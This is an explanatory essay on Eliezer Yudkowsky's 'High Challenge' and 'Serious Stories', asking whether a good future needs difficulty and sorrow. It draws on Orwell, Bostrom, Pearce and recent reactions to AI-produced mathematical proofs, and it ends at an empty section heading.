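# Yudkowsky's "High Challenge" and "Serious Stories": does a good future need difficulty and sorrow?

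## What are the two essays, and what problem do they address?

"High Challenge" (2008) and "Serious Stories" (2009) are short essays about what would make a future worth living in, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the first, he argues that people in a good future would still need difficult things to do. In the second, he asks whether they would also need some pain and sorrow. He leans towards thinking so, but ends the essay with the words "I don't know."

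Yudkowsky published "High Challenge" on 19 December 2008 and "Serious Stories" on 8 January 2009 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The essays later moved to LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of the blog. Late in 2008 the two men were also debating how suddenly AI might overtake humanity, and they and Sotala later made the debate into a book. Some of that background shows in the essays. In both, Yudkowsky takes seriously the possibility of a world where machines do all the work or grant most wishes, and he asks what people would do there.

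### The book and the series

Both essays appear in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), a six-book collection of Yudkowsky's posts. The fifth book, *Mere Goodness*, is about what makes things valuable. Its three parts cover failed theories of value, what a better theory would need, and how to apply such theories to real decisions. The two essays are items 14 and 15 of the seventeen in the middle part, *Value Theory*. "Sympathetic Minds" comes just before them, and just after them comes "Value is Fragile", which claims that losing one part of human value could make the future nearly worthless. The text hardly changed for the book, though "positive Singularity" in the blog version of "Serious Stories" became "positive intelligence explosion".

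Yudkowsky posted every day or two on Fun Theory, his name for the study of what would make a future worth living in. The LessWrong wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists 26 posts, to which he added a guide and a summary. Of the 26, the book includes only the two essays and "Sympathetic Minds". It leaves out the posts on novelty and boredom, on the harm that extra options can do, and on what it would be like to live beside far more capable minds.

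Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), which summarizes the series, is the quickest way to see what the two essays leave out. It condenses the series into advice for authors and futurists imagining a world where people would like to live. In that world, a person's life should keep getting better, but not in ways they can predict exactly. People should do interesting things with their own hands and brains, or with tools they understand, instead of pressing ever better buttons. Nobody should have to share a playing field with far more powerful beings. The third law comes from "High Challenge" and the twenty-fourth from "Serious Stories", so challenge and pain are two topics among many, and some of the other laws bear on them. For example, a life spent playing one superb video game after another might provide enough challenge but would still fail the twelfth law, which requires lasting consequences.

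Yudkowsky wrote the laws both for people planning a real future and for novelists, and the two groups sometimes need different advice. A planner could in principle change people's emotions so that they no longer minded being unnecessary, but a novel has to work on readers as they are now. This difference matters for "Serious Stories", where Yudkowsky reasons from what people want to read about to what they would want to live through.

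In *Ends*, the introduction to Book V, Rob Bensinger explains why a book about rationality includes this material. He describes fun theory as an attempt to work out our ideal vision of the future, down to the adventures people would go on and the music they would compose. He considers it a neglected branch of the study of value. Planning utopias has gone out of fashion, partly because it seems naive and partly because people have been so bad at turning utopias into realities. Bensinger worries that if everyone gives up on the question, a long series of sensible short-term choices may still add up to a future that nobody finds valuable. He also contrasts caring about the journey with caring only about the destination, a distinction central to "High Challenge". People playing a game do not usually want to skip to being declared the winner, but a person trying to save a relative's life should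 take whichever way works best, enjoyable or not.

Transhumanism, in Bensinger's definition, is the view that enough scientific and social progress could radically improve the human condition. Transhumanists disagree about what the improvement should aim at. Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain bad in itself. Eudaimonia, a Greek word, means a life that goes well as a whole, of which pleasure is only one part. Wireheading separates these two ideals most sharply. It means producing pleasure by directly stimulating or altering the brain, without the events that pleasure normally responds to. A hedonist has trouble saying what would be wrong with wireheading if it were safe and lasted. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom urges readers not to reject it reflexively, since the nearest things we know, such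 as drugs, are poor approximations. Yudkowsky uses the word Eutopia for a good place that people would want to live in, to distinguish it from the utopias of literature.

### Utopias that nobody wants to live in

The problem starts with those literary utopias. In "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun", written for the left-wing weekly *Tribune* under the name John Freeman (1943), George Orwell discussed the best-known attempts to describe a perfect life and found none of them attractive. H. G. Wells had written two novels in the 1920s about a world without war, poverty, dirt, disease or overwork. Orwell granted that everyone wants to be rid of those things, but doubted that anyone wants to live in Wells's world. William Morris's *News from Nowhere* left him with an impression of "watery melancholy". Jonathan Swift could describe human vice better than almost anyone, but the race he invented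 to admire, the rational horses of *Gulliver's Travels*, was dreary.

Orwell finds religious descriptions of happiness no more convincing. Preachers can terrify a congregation with Hell, but they have little to say about Heaven except words like "bliss". Nor is he persuaded by descriptions of simple pleasure. Voltaire gives a king and his mistress an endless round of feasting, hunting and love-making, and Orwell asks who would not be sick of it within weeks. He thought such descriptions fail because people can picture happiness only by contrast with effort or pain, an explanation that Yudkowsky examines in "Serious Stories". He also thought the problem mattered politically, because he saw a wish to escape an over-comfortable, over-rational world as one of the sources of Fascism.

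Yudkowsky opens "Serious Stories" with an even broader claim, that every utopia in philosophy, fiction or religion has been to some degree a place where you would not actually want to live. Neither writer asked anyone else, so the claim rests on their own reading and the hope that the reader will agree. It also conflates a place with its description, and a dull description does not prove that the place is dull. Heaven is a weaker example than it looks. A commenter under "31 Laws of Fun", an agnostic who had spent two years at a Bible college, pointed out that the closing chapters of Revelation describe a city in heavily symbolic terms and do not mention an eternity of hymns. Another replied that people today still commonly imagine Heaven as endless hymns. That seems a fair point about what people have managed to imagine, but it does little to settle whether a heaven could be worth having.

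Orwell concluded only that socialists should aim at human brotherhood, which may bring happiness as a by-product, and should not prophesy in detail. Yudkowsky wants more detail because he thinks leaving it out does harm. One of his examples is the argument that people who lived much longer would be bored. The LessWrong wiki's *Fun Theory* lists the targets of this argument: research on extending life, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), transhumanism in general, and occasionally the whole Enlightenment ideal of a better future. Yudkowsky has in mind Leon Kass and the President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush, as well as the novelist Susan Ertz's quip about people who long for immortality but cannot fill a rainy Sunday afternoon. Philosophers had already found flaws in such arguments, but Yudkowsky thinks the quip will keep sounding plausible until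 somebody can describe what people would do with that afternoon.

Yudkowsky had made an earlier attempt in *Singularity Fun Theory*, a web page of January 2002 that now carries a note saying the later series has replaced it. There he proposed that minds could have fun without limit by solving complex new problems, provided that they cared about the solutions and that the supply of problems grew faster than their ability to see through them. He offered this as one workable kind of fun, not necessarily the best or the only one. He also held that nobody could write an enjoyable story about life after a successful Singularity, but that this didn't count against such a life, because human emotions are adapted to a hostile universe. He is less comfortable with that view in "Serious Stories", where he suspects that being unable to think of a single story he would want to read about a future might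 have been a clue to why he would not want to live in it.

### An ordinary day

The series proper begins with "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun" (17 December 2008), which argues that people go wrong when they imagine a perfect world because they picture the moment of hearing the good news. According to LessWrong's rerun summary, they imagine being told that they no longer have to work, when they should imagine a typical moment of daily life ten years later. The first of the "31 Laws" is to think of an ordinary day in the life of someone who has been getting used to the place for a while. Streets of gold and an end to labour are wonderful news for a poor and exhausted peasant, but they might not be much fun two months later.

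A second mistake is to fill the perfect world with things people believe they ought to enjoy. Yudkowsky's example is again the hymn-singing, which does not sound like endless fun. Nobody can point this out, because a believer is supposed to enjoy praying.

The test explains some of Orwell's results without his theory of contrast. A writer who starts with present miseries and removes them has described a relief, and relief wears off. In "High Challenge" Yudkowsky applies the same thought to a world where machines do everything. Permanent idleness "sounds like good news" to someone who still has a job. But the test is better for rejecting futures than for recommending them, and it depends on how a person would feel after long adjustment, which is hard to guess by thought alone. It also assumes that people get used to things roughly as they do now. If engineers could alter a brain so that every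 day felt like the day of the good news, the ordinary day would pass the test easily, and anyone who still objected to that life would need another reason.

### What Fun Theory is for

One of Yudkowsky's three reasons for working on this is hope. If every picture of the future looks like a terrible place to live, people will put less effort into bringing about a good one, and the future will be worse. He mentions the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined superintelligent machines keeping humans as pets, and says it is not exactly Moravec's fault if this falls short of utopia, since utopias are very hard to construct. But he advises people to think vaguely about the hopes of the future and specifically about the horrors of the past, and to spend most of their time in the present. The "31 Laws" end by warning that imagining much better worlds in concrete detail can drain a person, so on this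 point he is closer to Orwell than he first appears.

Another reason is theodicy, the attempt to justify God's permitting evil. Epicurus is credited with the argument that a god able and willing to prevent evil would have done so. Defenders of God can reply that a world without hardship would have no room for responsibility or self-reliance, and that reply is hard to answer if the only alternative you can offer is Wells's hygienic garden suburb. Yudkowsky answers by describing a world that would be better by the defenders' own standards. Losing both legs because another driver crashed into you, for example, does little for your self-reliance. He only needs to point to clear improvements on this world, not know what the best possible one would look like.

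This is in slight tension with "Serious Stories". The idea that a good life needs some pain is close to what defenders of God have long argued, and Yudkowsky admits that he had to overcome a trained revulsion to consider it. The two positions are compatible, however, because a world might need some sorrow and still contain far too much of it.

The remaining reason concerns AI. Yudkowsky thinks that when people imagine a future without humans, they remove a few obviously human details, such as a taste for peanut butter, but still picture minds that love beauty, enjoy finishing a task and get bored with repetition. They assume that any intelligent being would have these traits. Yudkowsky holds that the traits are part of a complicated human inheritance, and that an AI with some arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would care about none of them. He lists what goes into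 a good life to show how much could be lost.

The essays need a way to decide what belongs in a good life. Yudkowsky's test is whether, on reflection, you would actually want something for yourself and for others. He does not appeal to God or to a law of nature. As background, the "Prolegomena" argues that human values have no supernatural source, so people may reasonably look into what they want, and that no outside authority has ruled that the future must not be fun. Because the test depends on what people want, the essays are conversational. Yudkowsky describes a case, reports his own reaction and leaves readers to consider whether they share it.

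Relying on readers' reflection also limits what the essays can prove. Bensinger warns of a gap between how we think we wish we would act and how we actually wish we would act, so even careful reflection may give a wrong answer. A reader who reflects honestly and still prefers effortless bliss has broken no rule that Yudkowsky can point to. In "High Challenge", he turns down such a life himself mainly because he does not want to become that sort of creature, and he regards that as a justification.

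## Does a good future need difficulty?

Yudkowsky begins "High Challenge" with the familiar prediction that machines will do all the work, including intellectual work such as engineering, while people sit back and own the capital. He imagines that people with nothing to do might be bored, so they play computer games, which will be much better than ours. But games contain tasks that take effort, if only for ten minutes at a time, so someone writes programs that take over whenever a player gets stuck. It looks wasteful for one programmer to make a game harder while another makes it easier, so the next step is to make games easy from the start. Players want gold and experience points, and an easier game would give them more of both per hour. The scenario ends with people staring forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN", and perhaps with somebody building a robot to do the staring.

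People want to get the gold by playing, but the joke assumes that they play in order to have it. Yudkowsky describes a computer game as synthetic work, less stressful and more absorbing than most jobs, but also artificial and isolating. He suggests that futurists should aim to remove low-quality work to make way for high-quality work, instead of dreaming of "getting rid of work".

Yudkowsky does not define quality, and players who commented on the essay disagreed about what they enjoy. One wrote that a game is no fun without failing at it repeatedly. Another, who had spent over 1,000 hours on *World of Warcraft*, attributed its appeal to clear goals and a steady trickle of rewards, and compared the effect to wireheading. The second comment is awkward for Yudkowsky because, if a feeling of progress keeps many people playing, a designer could supply that feeling while giving them very little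 difficulty to overcome.

### Valuing a result and valuing a path

Yudkowsky mainly argues that some goals cannot give meaning to a very long life because people can finish them. He looks for goals that are good to pursue, not just good to satisfy. In his terms, this means valuing 4D states, which extend through time, as well as 3D states, which are conditions of the world at one moment.

Let s_0, ..., s_T be the states of the world from a starting time to a final time T. A 3D valuation, V(s_T), depends only on the final state, while a 4D valuation, V(s_0, ..., s_T), can depend on the whole path. To show that someone's values are 4D, you need two paths that end in exactly the same state but that the person values differently.

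A climber spends five days getting up a mountain. In another version, she sleeps through those five days while a machine carries her to the summit, blisters her feet, implants the memory of a climb and removes every trace of its work. The two worlds are identical on the final evening, so any function V(s_T) of the final state must give them the same value. If you think she achieved something only in the first version, you value the path.

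A commenter under "High Challenge" doubted that the distinction means much, because memories are physical and so already belong to the 3D state. The commenter also couldn't think of a final state worth less than the whole path leading to it. But if only memory mattered, the machine would have given the climber everything. The commenter could accept this, and we can't refute it with notation. But it would be odd to add that a real climb becomes worthless once the climber forgets it.

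A better version of the objection is that a real machine would leave traces. If the laws of physics are reversible, a complete description of the final state fixes everything that came before, so you could reconstruct the path from s_T and rewrite any 4D valuation as a very complicated 3D one. This is correct, but you would still care about the climb and would be using the traces only as evidence about it.

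The notation also shows a gap in Yudkowsky's argument, since valuing a process does not imply valuing a difficult one. The sum of the pleasure at each moment, v(s_0) + v(s_1) + ... + v(s_T), is a 4D valuation too, and centuries of effortless bliss would score very well on it. Yudkowsky notices the gap, but his main response is that he himself would refuse such a life.

### Goals that end

"High Challenge" conflates two claims, that it matters how a goal is achieved and that a lasting goal must be one nobody can complete. Neither implies the other. Climbing Everest on foot requires reaching the top in a particular way, but people complete it. Keeping the world free of disease never ends, but you can check whether it is free of disease today without knowing how it got that way.

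A goal is also not worthwhile just because it is endless. In a follow-up essay, *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky quotes a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* about Peer, a man whose software gives him a new passion at random intervals. Peer has carved 162,329 table legs and cannot imagine anything more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying, partly because the latest leg teaches Peer nothing he had not already learned from the others.

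A life can also continue without an endless goal. Another commenter, borrowing an idea from James Carse's book *Finite and Infinite Games*, noted that a basketball match is over in an hour but the sport goes on. Someone could likewise finish one project after another, as long as worthwhile projects keep coming. These might run out, because learning uses up fun. A novice learns ideas from a first Rubik's Cube that apply to many other puzzles, and so learns much less from a bigger cube. Yudkowsky replies that learning also brings previously impossible problems within reach, and that people who become more intelligent will find still more. He expects people to outgrow their present minds long before they exhaust the problems suited to those minds. He calls this sufficient reason for hope, though not conclusive.

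Yudkowsky makes a large exception for goals where only the result matters. In his example, you have worked on a cure for cancer for twenty years, learning new skills and making friends, when an alien superintelligence offers you a finished cure for thirty dollars. He argues that you should take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun you might have in solving the problem. Curing cancer is a good goal for people now, but not for a galactic civilization that did it long ago.

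You can value both the patients' health, which depends on the final state, and the researcher's twenty years of work, which depends on the path, and still think the health matters far more. So the exception shows only that a valuable enough result can outweigh the work, not that the work was worthless. It leaves open what to do when the result is worth less.

The essay ends with a running race. The other runners must be real, and you must have a real chance to win or lose, with nobody choosing the winner in advance. You must run with your own skill and willpower instead of pressing a button marked "Win", and a conscious being must experience the race. Yudkowsky notes that you did not design your own leg muscles, so a race between robot cars would be a purer contest between their designers. When readers objected that the designers did not design their own brains either, he replied that he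 had written "purer", not "pure". How much of the effort is your own is therefore a matter of degree, and he gives no rule for how much help is too much.

### If a machine could do it at once

The hardest problem for the argument is a machine that could finish in a second whatever you are struggling with. A commenter under "Complex Novelty" argued that if people can copy insights straight into their brains, learning that way takes no true effort, but if they pretend the machine does not exist and learn the old way, there is no true victory.

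In later essays Yudkowsky considers several ways in which a powerful machine might spoil a challenge. In *Free to Optimize*, an AI intervenes to make sure you have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. Its gift is only 0.025% of the total, but it would have given you the whole million if you had earned nothing. Your work therefore makes no difference to how much you end up with unless you earn more than a million.

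Now suppose the AI's policy is to give you a flat million dollars and leave the rest to you. If you earn w dollars, you finish with 1,000,000 + w, which in this case is $1,999,750. This AI helps you much more, and it interferes less because every dollar you earn still adds a dollar to your total. Yudkowsky's remedy is a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to use, and no meddling in individual lives. People could plan around these rules, as airplane designers plan around gravity, instead of praying for exceptions. One reader worried that rules good enough to improve human life might have to be so complicated that living under them would be like living under an alien mind. This seems a serious difficulty, since even a rule that stops falling rocks from crushing people would have to include some way of telling people from other objects.

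A machine can also spoil a challenge by offering help that you refuse. In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky imagines a game with a corridor, always visible out of the corner of your eye, that leads past every enemy to the goal and gives you all the items you could have won. He thinks the game would be less fun even if you never took the corridor. Players' reports in the comments partly support him. One said that *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* is otherwise well designed but is undermined by ventilation shafts that lead around almost every obstacle. Another plays *Skyrim* on a hard setting and feels tempted to lower the difficulty after every bad battle, but still finds the hard setting more satisfying. An easy way out seems to reduce the enjoyment of a challenge without eliminating it.

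Even if the machine neither acts nor offers, people may know that it is far better than they are. *Amputation of Destiny* discusses the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Superintelligent Minds run it for everyone's benefit, and its citizens have almost everything except a sense of being useful. They play very complicated games that have no lasting consequences. They also do good works among less advanced civilizations, but Yudkowsky does not think this can justify their existence, because the Minds could do the job better and because rescuing people, like curing cancer, is a goal to achieve as fast as possible and be done with. Their situation is the reason for his law against sharing a playing field with far more powerful beings.

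Yudkowsky also wants people to grow gradually into Minds. A commenter pointed out that somebody would want to do this immediately and would then overshadow everyone else, just as a machine would. Slowing that person down for the sake of the others would be a strange way to protect people's freedom to shape their own lives.

Yudkowsky's proposals deal fairly well with unwanted help, but they do less for people who have asked the machine to stand back and know they could always ask it to return.

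### Games without machines

The other half of the dilemma, that you cannot truly win if you ignore the machine, is weaker than it looks. The philosopher Bernard Suits, author of *The Grasshopper*, described games as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". On this view, a mountaineer's goal is to reach the top by climbing, so taking a helicopter would not achieve it. In the notation above, the goal is a set of paths, and a machine that produces only the right final state has not reached it.

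Bostrom uses the same case in *Deep Utopia* (2024). According to *Book Review*, he observes that people can already hire a helicopter to the summit of Everest, and that everyone knows this would be cheating. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), the philosopher Harvey Lederman notes that chess has never been more popular, decades after a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. But he also mentions the Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost to a Google program and retired because even the best human could no longer be the best player. Whether a machine's ability spoils the challenge seems to depend on whether the player wants to play well or to be the best.

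Lederman prefers to call these activities "artificial projects", since they include learning a piano piece and skiing to the South Pole as well as chess. The victory in them is real but no longer useful. Bostrom tries to restore some of the usefulness. For example, one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb would help somebody. *Book Review* calls this a little gimmicky, which seems right, because the need exists only to give the climber something to do. Religious rituals and promises to the dead are better examples, since a robot cannot carry them out for you.

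Bostrom also mentions zones where utopia would not apply, so that a climber who fell into a crevasse would really die. The reviewer likes this idea best but asks what should happen if the dying climber begs for rescue. A rescue would mean the danger was partly pretence, but without one the utopia would let someone die who wants to live.

Another worry in the review is about sport. If scientists could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you will lift, a weightlifting contest would mostly test who followed the training plan. By Yudkowsky's standard the contest would still be real, because predicting the winner is not the same as choosing one, but it might not be worth entering.

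Udell draws a bleaker conclusion from *Deep Utopia*, that machines will be better than us at leisure as well as work. If a machine could painlessly put the knowledge in your head, studying in order to learn would be just masochism. That follows if knowledge is all you want from studying. Someone who enjoys working things out would have a reason to refuse the machine, but would be studying for a different purpose from most students today.

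### Is a theorem like a cure for cancer?

Mathematicians have recently had to face this question in practice. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 research papers by an AI. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, calls the release a watershed in the history of mathematics. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI system, Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The organization behind Lean and another mathematical body confirmed the proof the next day (Landymore 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann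 Hypothesis*).

Many mathematicians are not delighted by AI's results, according to De Toffoli and Duede in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. If a theorem were like a cure for cancer, they should be. Some of their reasons have little to do with challenge, such as fear for jobs and anger at how the companies announced the results. Others concern what mathematicians wanted from a proof.

Lederman grew up believing that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well, and he feared that AI would take this away. But he came to think that discoveries matter because of their effects. Alexander Fleming's work on penicillin saved thousands of lives, perhaps millions. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier, we would not think Fleming's life any worse. Lederman also sees something narcissistic in regretting the end of other people's suffering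 because you lose the chance to be a hero. He arrives at the same exception Yudkowsky makes for cancer, but from the opposite starting point.

Fleming did not know about the alien, which weakens the example. He still had to make the discovery himself, and people still needed it. A mathematician today can look up the machine's proof before starting. Lederman himself still grieves. He writes that he was trained to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it. He compares the loss to that of the dying dialects in the Italian valley where his in-laws live, which people can reasonably mourn without wanting to return to the poverty of fifty years ago.

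Several mathematicians and writers on mathematics argue instead that the aim of mathematics was always human understanding. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a widespread feeling that proofs served as a proxy for understanding, and proposes giving academic credit for explanations that show why an idea is natural. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems the residue of mathematical work and understanding its product. The Riemann proof shows that a theorem can be proved without being understood. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

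This leaves mathematicians plenty to do for now. Calegari argues that even solving every problem in the Langlands program, a web of conjectures linking different parts of mathematics, would not finish number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry. But understanding is also a state a person can reach, and a machine might provide it. An AI that could explain the Riemann proof clearly would answer Buzzard's complaint. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) writes that AI systems are already producing beautiful new ideas, and that all mathematicians will soon learn how it feels to be unable to keep up. If understanding is the whole aim, mathematicians should welcome the best available teacher, just as the cancer researcher should accept the cure.

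Understanding may never have been mathematicians' only aim. McBurnett also quotes a lecture by Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, who wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on being "first" to solve a problem and more on digesting proofs. He would not need to ask for this if they had cared only about understanding. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes a complicated mix of feelings on finding that OpenAI's results included a question he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. Such reactions suggest that people also wanted to make the discoveries themselves. They do not show how much of that was love of the challenge and how much was a wish for recognition, which a machine can also take away.

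For results that people urgently need, Yudkowsky's exception still seems right. It does not settle the case of the Riemann hypothesis, since nobody urgently needed the proof. A helicopter flight up Everest leaves the mountain there for the next climber, but taking the quick answer here means that nobody can now be the first to prove the theorem. A student can still try to find another proof without looking at the first, and may learn a great deal. *31 Laws of Fun* allows for this when it warns that telling people truths they have not yet worked out does not always help them. But the student will still know that they could look up the answer, much like the player who can see the corridor.

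## Does a good future need pain or sorrow?

A hard problem doesn't have to be painful, so a future could be full of challenge and contain almost no suffering. In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky asks whether such a future would be missing something. He begins with his own childhood attempts at fiction, which failed because he wanted things to go well for his characters. He credits the novelist Orson Scott Card with helping him overcome this by teaching that stories are about people's pain. Jack Bickham, who wrote guides to writing, taught that every scene must end in disaster.

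Yudkowsky makes himself consider an argument that every good life must contain a little pain. Its first premise is that a world contains no stories worth reading if nothing ever goes wrong there, or if nobody there feels pain or sorrow. Its second is that you would not want to live in a world you would not want to read about.

To support the first premise, Yudkowsky describes reading a story where everything goes right, such as one where the villain apologises before the final battle and becomes the hero's friend. He compares the effect to a fingernail scraping on a blackboard at the base of your spine, and wonders whether a life "without a single drop of rain" would feel the same.

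Yudkowsky does not simply accept the argument. He says the best story and the best life have to meet different criteria. Most people have gone a long time without being shot at, and their lives are no emptier for it. This shows that a good story can make a bad life, but the second premise requires that a dull story make a bad life. One commenter under *Serious Stories* seems to be a counterexample to that premise, since they like to read about people who face real obstacles and feel the pain, but want to spend their own life at a computer doing accounts. An afternoon with old friends can also be delightful to have and tedious to read about.

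### Why stories need trouble

Yudkowsky offers three possible explanations for our dislike of stories where all goes well. Perhaps stories need striving rather than pain, in which case a future with enough challenge doesn't need pain either. Perhaps the discomfort is a pointless fault in the brain that engineers could edit out. Or perhaps pain is easier to produce than equally intense pleasure. Writers have to exaggerate everything to move a distant reader, and happiness may not be able to "shout loud enough" to do so.

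Yudkowsky says that the idea about striving might be tested, but he does not test it. He lists some legendary stories, from the *Iliad* to *The Godfather*, and asks whether any of them isn't tragic. A commenter replied with comedies. *Lysistrata* is still funny after more than 2,000 years, and *Don Quixote* has outlasted the kind of story it made fun of. So a great story need not be a tragedy. But Don Quixote takes many beatings, and *Lysistrata* is set during a war, so neither shows that a story can do without trouble. Another commenter proposed "The Egg", a popular and very short story that works by surprising the reader with an idea. That is a better counterexample, although the main character has just died in a car crash. Wonder can evidently hold a reader's attention for a page or two, but holding it for a whole novel would be harder.

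The claim that pain is easier to produce is more plausible. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky says that an unskilled torturer can cause worse pain in thirty seconds than an extremely skilled lover can cause pleasure in thirty minutes. He distinguishes this from loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. In 2009 he gave the usual ratio as between 2 and 2.5. Economists mostly infer such ratios from the bets people accept and the prices they ask, so the figure reflects people's choices more than the strength of their feelings. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between torture and sex is much bigger than that. But his evidence is thin. He had read about the instruments that torturers used on accused witches, and he says he has no experience of torture or drugs. One commenter thought that orgasms could match pain in intensity, and that the real difference is that pain lasts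 longer.

When LessWrong reran the essay in 2013, readers disagreed about whether the imbalance was inevitable. One thought suffering is easier to reach than a good life for the same reason that it is easier to be wrong than right. Another replied that the two targets are the same size and humans just happen to face the bad one. Evolution offers some support for the reply. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a second but can rarely gain as much that quickly. It makes sense, then, that evolution made sudden pain so strong, but an engineer would not have to do the same.

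It also isn't clear that we should want to fix the imbalance between pain and pleasure. The victim of a skilled torturer will do anything to make the pain stop, and Yudkowsky asks whether people would do anything to prolong an equally strong pleasure.

### Happiness by contrast

Orwell's theory is that people can picture happiness only by contrast. If so, they would need some pain even if joy could be as intense as agony. Dickens could make a poor family look happy over a roast goose because they seldom had one. If feelings also work by contrast, removing the worst pains would just make a milder pain the new worst. Someone who had never felt anything worse than a speck of dust in the eye might find the speck as bad as torture.

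Yudkowsky's first answer is that nothing in the logic of preference requires this. Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that a bad day has a utility of −10, an ordinary day 0 and a wonderful day 5. A lottery with a 70% chance of a wonderful day and a 30% chance of a bad one is worth

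0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−10) = 0.5,

so the agent slightly prefers it to an ordinary day. Now add 100 to every outcome. The lottery is worth

0.7 × 105 + 0.3 × 90 = 100.5,

and the ordinary day is worth 100. The agent still prefers the lottery, by the same 0.5. Since the probabilities add up to 1, a constant raises every option equally and changes no choice. Yudkowsky adds a trillion and says that it is literally the same utility function. The zero is only a convention, and a utility of −10 does not mean that anyone is suffering.

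Human feelings may be different. In a simple model of adaptation, you feel the gap between how well things are going, x, and the level you are used to, r:

felt happiness = x − r.

Each day, r moves halfway towards x. If your circumstances jump from 0 to 10 and stay there, you feel 10 on the first day, 5 on the second, 2.5 on the third and soon almost nothing. After years at 100, a day at 90 feels like −10, just as a day at −10 did when you were used to 0. Adding 100 to everything makes no lasting difference to how such a creature feels, so Orwell looks right about it.

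But even this creature can be happy without pain. If its life improves by 1 every day, r never catches up, and felt happiness settles at 2. Steady improvement, which Yudkowsky recommends for other reasons, would provide the contrast for as long as it could continue.

The way r moves also depends on the brain, and brains could change. Yudkowsky guesses that engineers could make every roast goose as delightful to someone who has never starved as it is to a starving person. He worries that this comes close to deleting boredom, but he thinks people could keep enjoying an old pleasure and still look for new ones. He also doubts that a single scale is enough for both pleasure and pain, because the brain has distinct circuits for positive and negative feedback. If the negative circuits were gone, weak pleasures would not necessarily start to hurt.

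### People who feel little pain

As evidence, Yudkowsky mentions people born without any sense of pain, and says he has never heard that insufficient pleasure becomes intolerable to them. He is relying on the absence of such reports rather than on a study. A reader of the rerun also noted that these people lack only one sensation and can still suffer. They may have felt plenty of grief, for example, which would provide the contrast with pleasure.

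Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels little pain and little anxiety, is a better test. She needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation known to be painful. After a hip replacement, she rated her pain 0 out of 10 every time, except for a single 1 on the first evening. If Orwell's theory held for physical pain, a mild ache should have seemed terrible to her because she had hardly known a worse one, but she barely noticed it. However, she is only one person, and she feels little suffering rather than none.

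Her case also shows that pain warns of injury. She has had many cuts and burns without feeling them, and has often noticed a burn by its smell. A commenter under "Serious Stories" mentioned a girl who did not find pain unpleasant and injured herself so badly that she is now mostly blind. Yudkowsky accepts that pain is useful, but guesses that an urge to avoid certain things could serve the same purpose without the intolerable feeling.

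### Abolishing suffering

The British philosopher David Pearce has built a programme, abolitionism, on that possibility. His online essay *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) proposes using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to end suffering in all sentient life. In a 2025 interview with William Joy, he describes replacing the biology of suffering with "a more civilized signalling system". People would always feel well, but how well would depend on what was happening to them. EA Forum's *David Pearce* contrasts these "gradients" of bliss with constant maximum bliss, which could not guide anyone.

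The lottery shows why gradients might work. If a hand in the fire feels like 90 and a hand out of it feels like 100, you have the same reason to move your hand as someone for whom they feel like −10 and 0. But you might not move it fast enough. A commenter observed that pain is hard to ignore. You could learn to sleep in a ship's engine room, but a stubbed toe grabs your attention. Pearce's signals would have to interrupt people without hurting them. Another reader thought this possible because addiction can replace joy with a joyless urge, so an urge to avoid harm might also exist without pain. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since addicts who resist the urge are often miserable.

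Pearce's best argument is that people have defended pain before and been wrong. *The End of Suffering*, in Philosophy Now, reports that Zurich once outlawed anaesthesia because the city fathers considered pain a punishment for the first sin. Charles Meigs, a nineteenth-century professor of obstetrics, thought labour pains desirable and healthy. Pearce suggests that our belief in the need for emotional pain may one day seem as quaint as these views.

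A commenter under "Serious Stories" asked whether a child who grew up in a world without pain should introduce the kinds of pain that Yudkowsky wants to keep. If not, we may be reluctant to give them up only because we are used to them. Someone replied that people raised so differently might want very different things, and that their wishes need not guide us. That may be true, but then it is hard to see why our wishes should settle the matter for our descendants.

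Abolitionism also covers animals. Pearce (2009), in *Guest blogger David Pearce answers your questions (part 3)*, says that pleasure and pain seem to be common to all vertebrates and perhaps other animals. Yudkowsky's case for sorrow depends on stories and on what people want on reflection, so even if it is right about people, it gives no reason to leave other animals in pain.

### The path of courage

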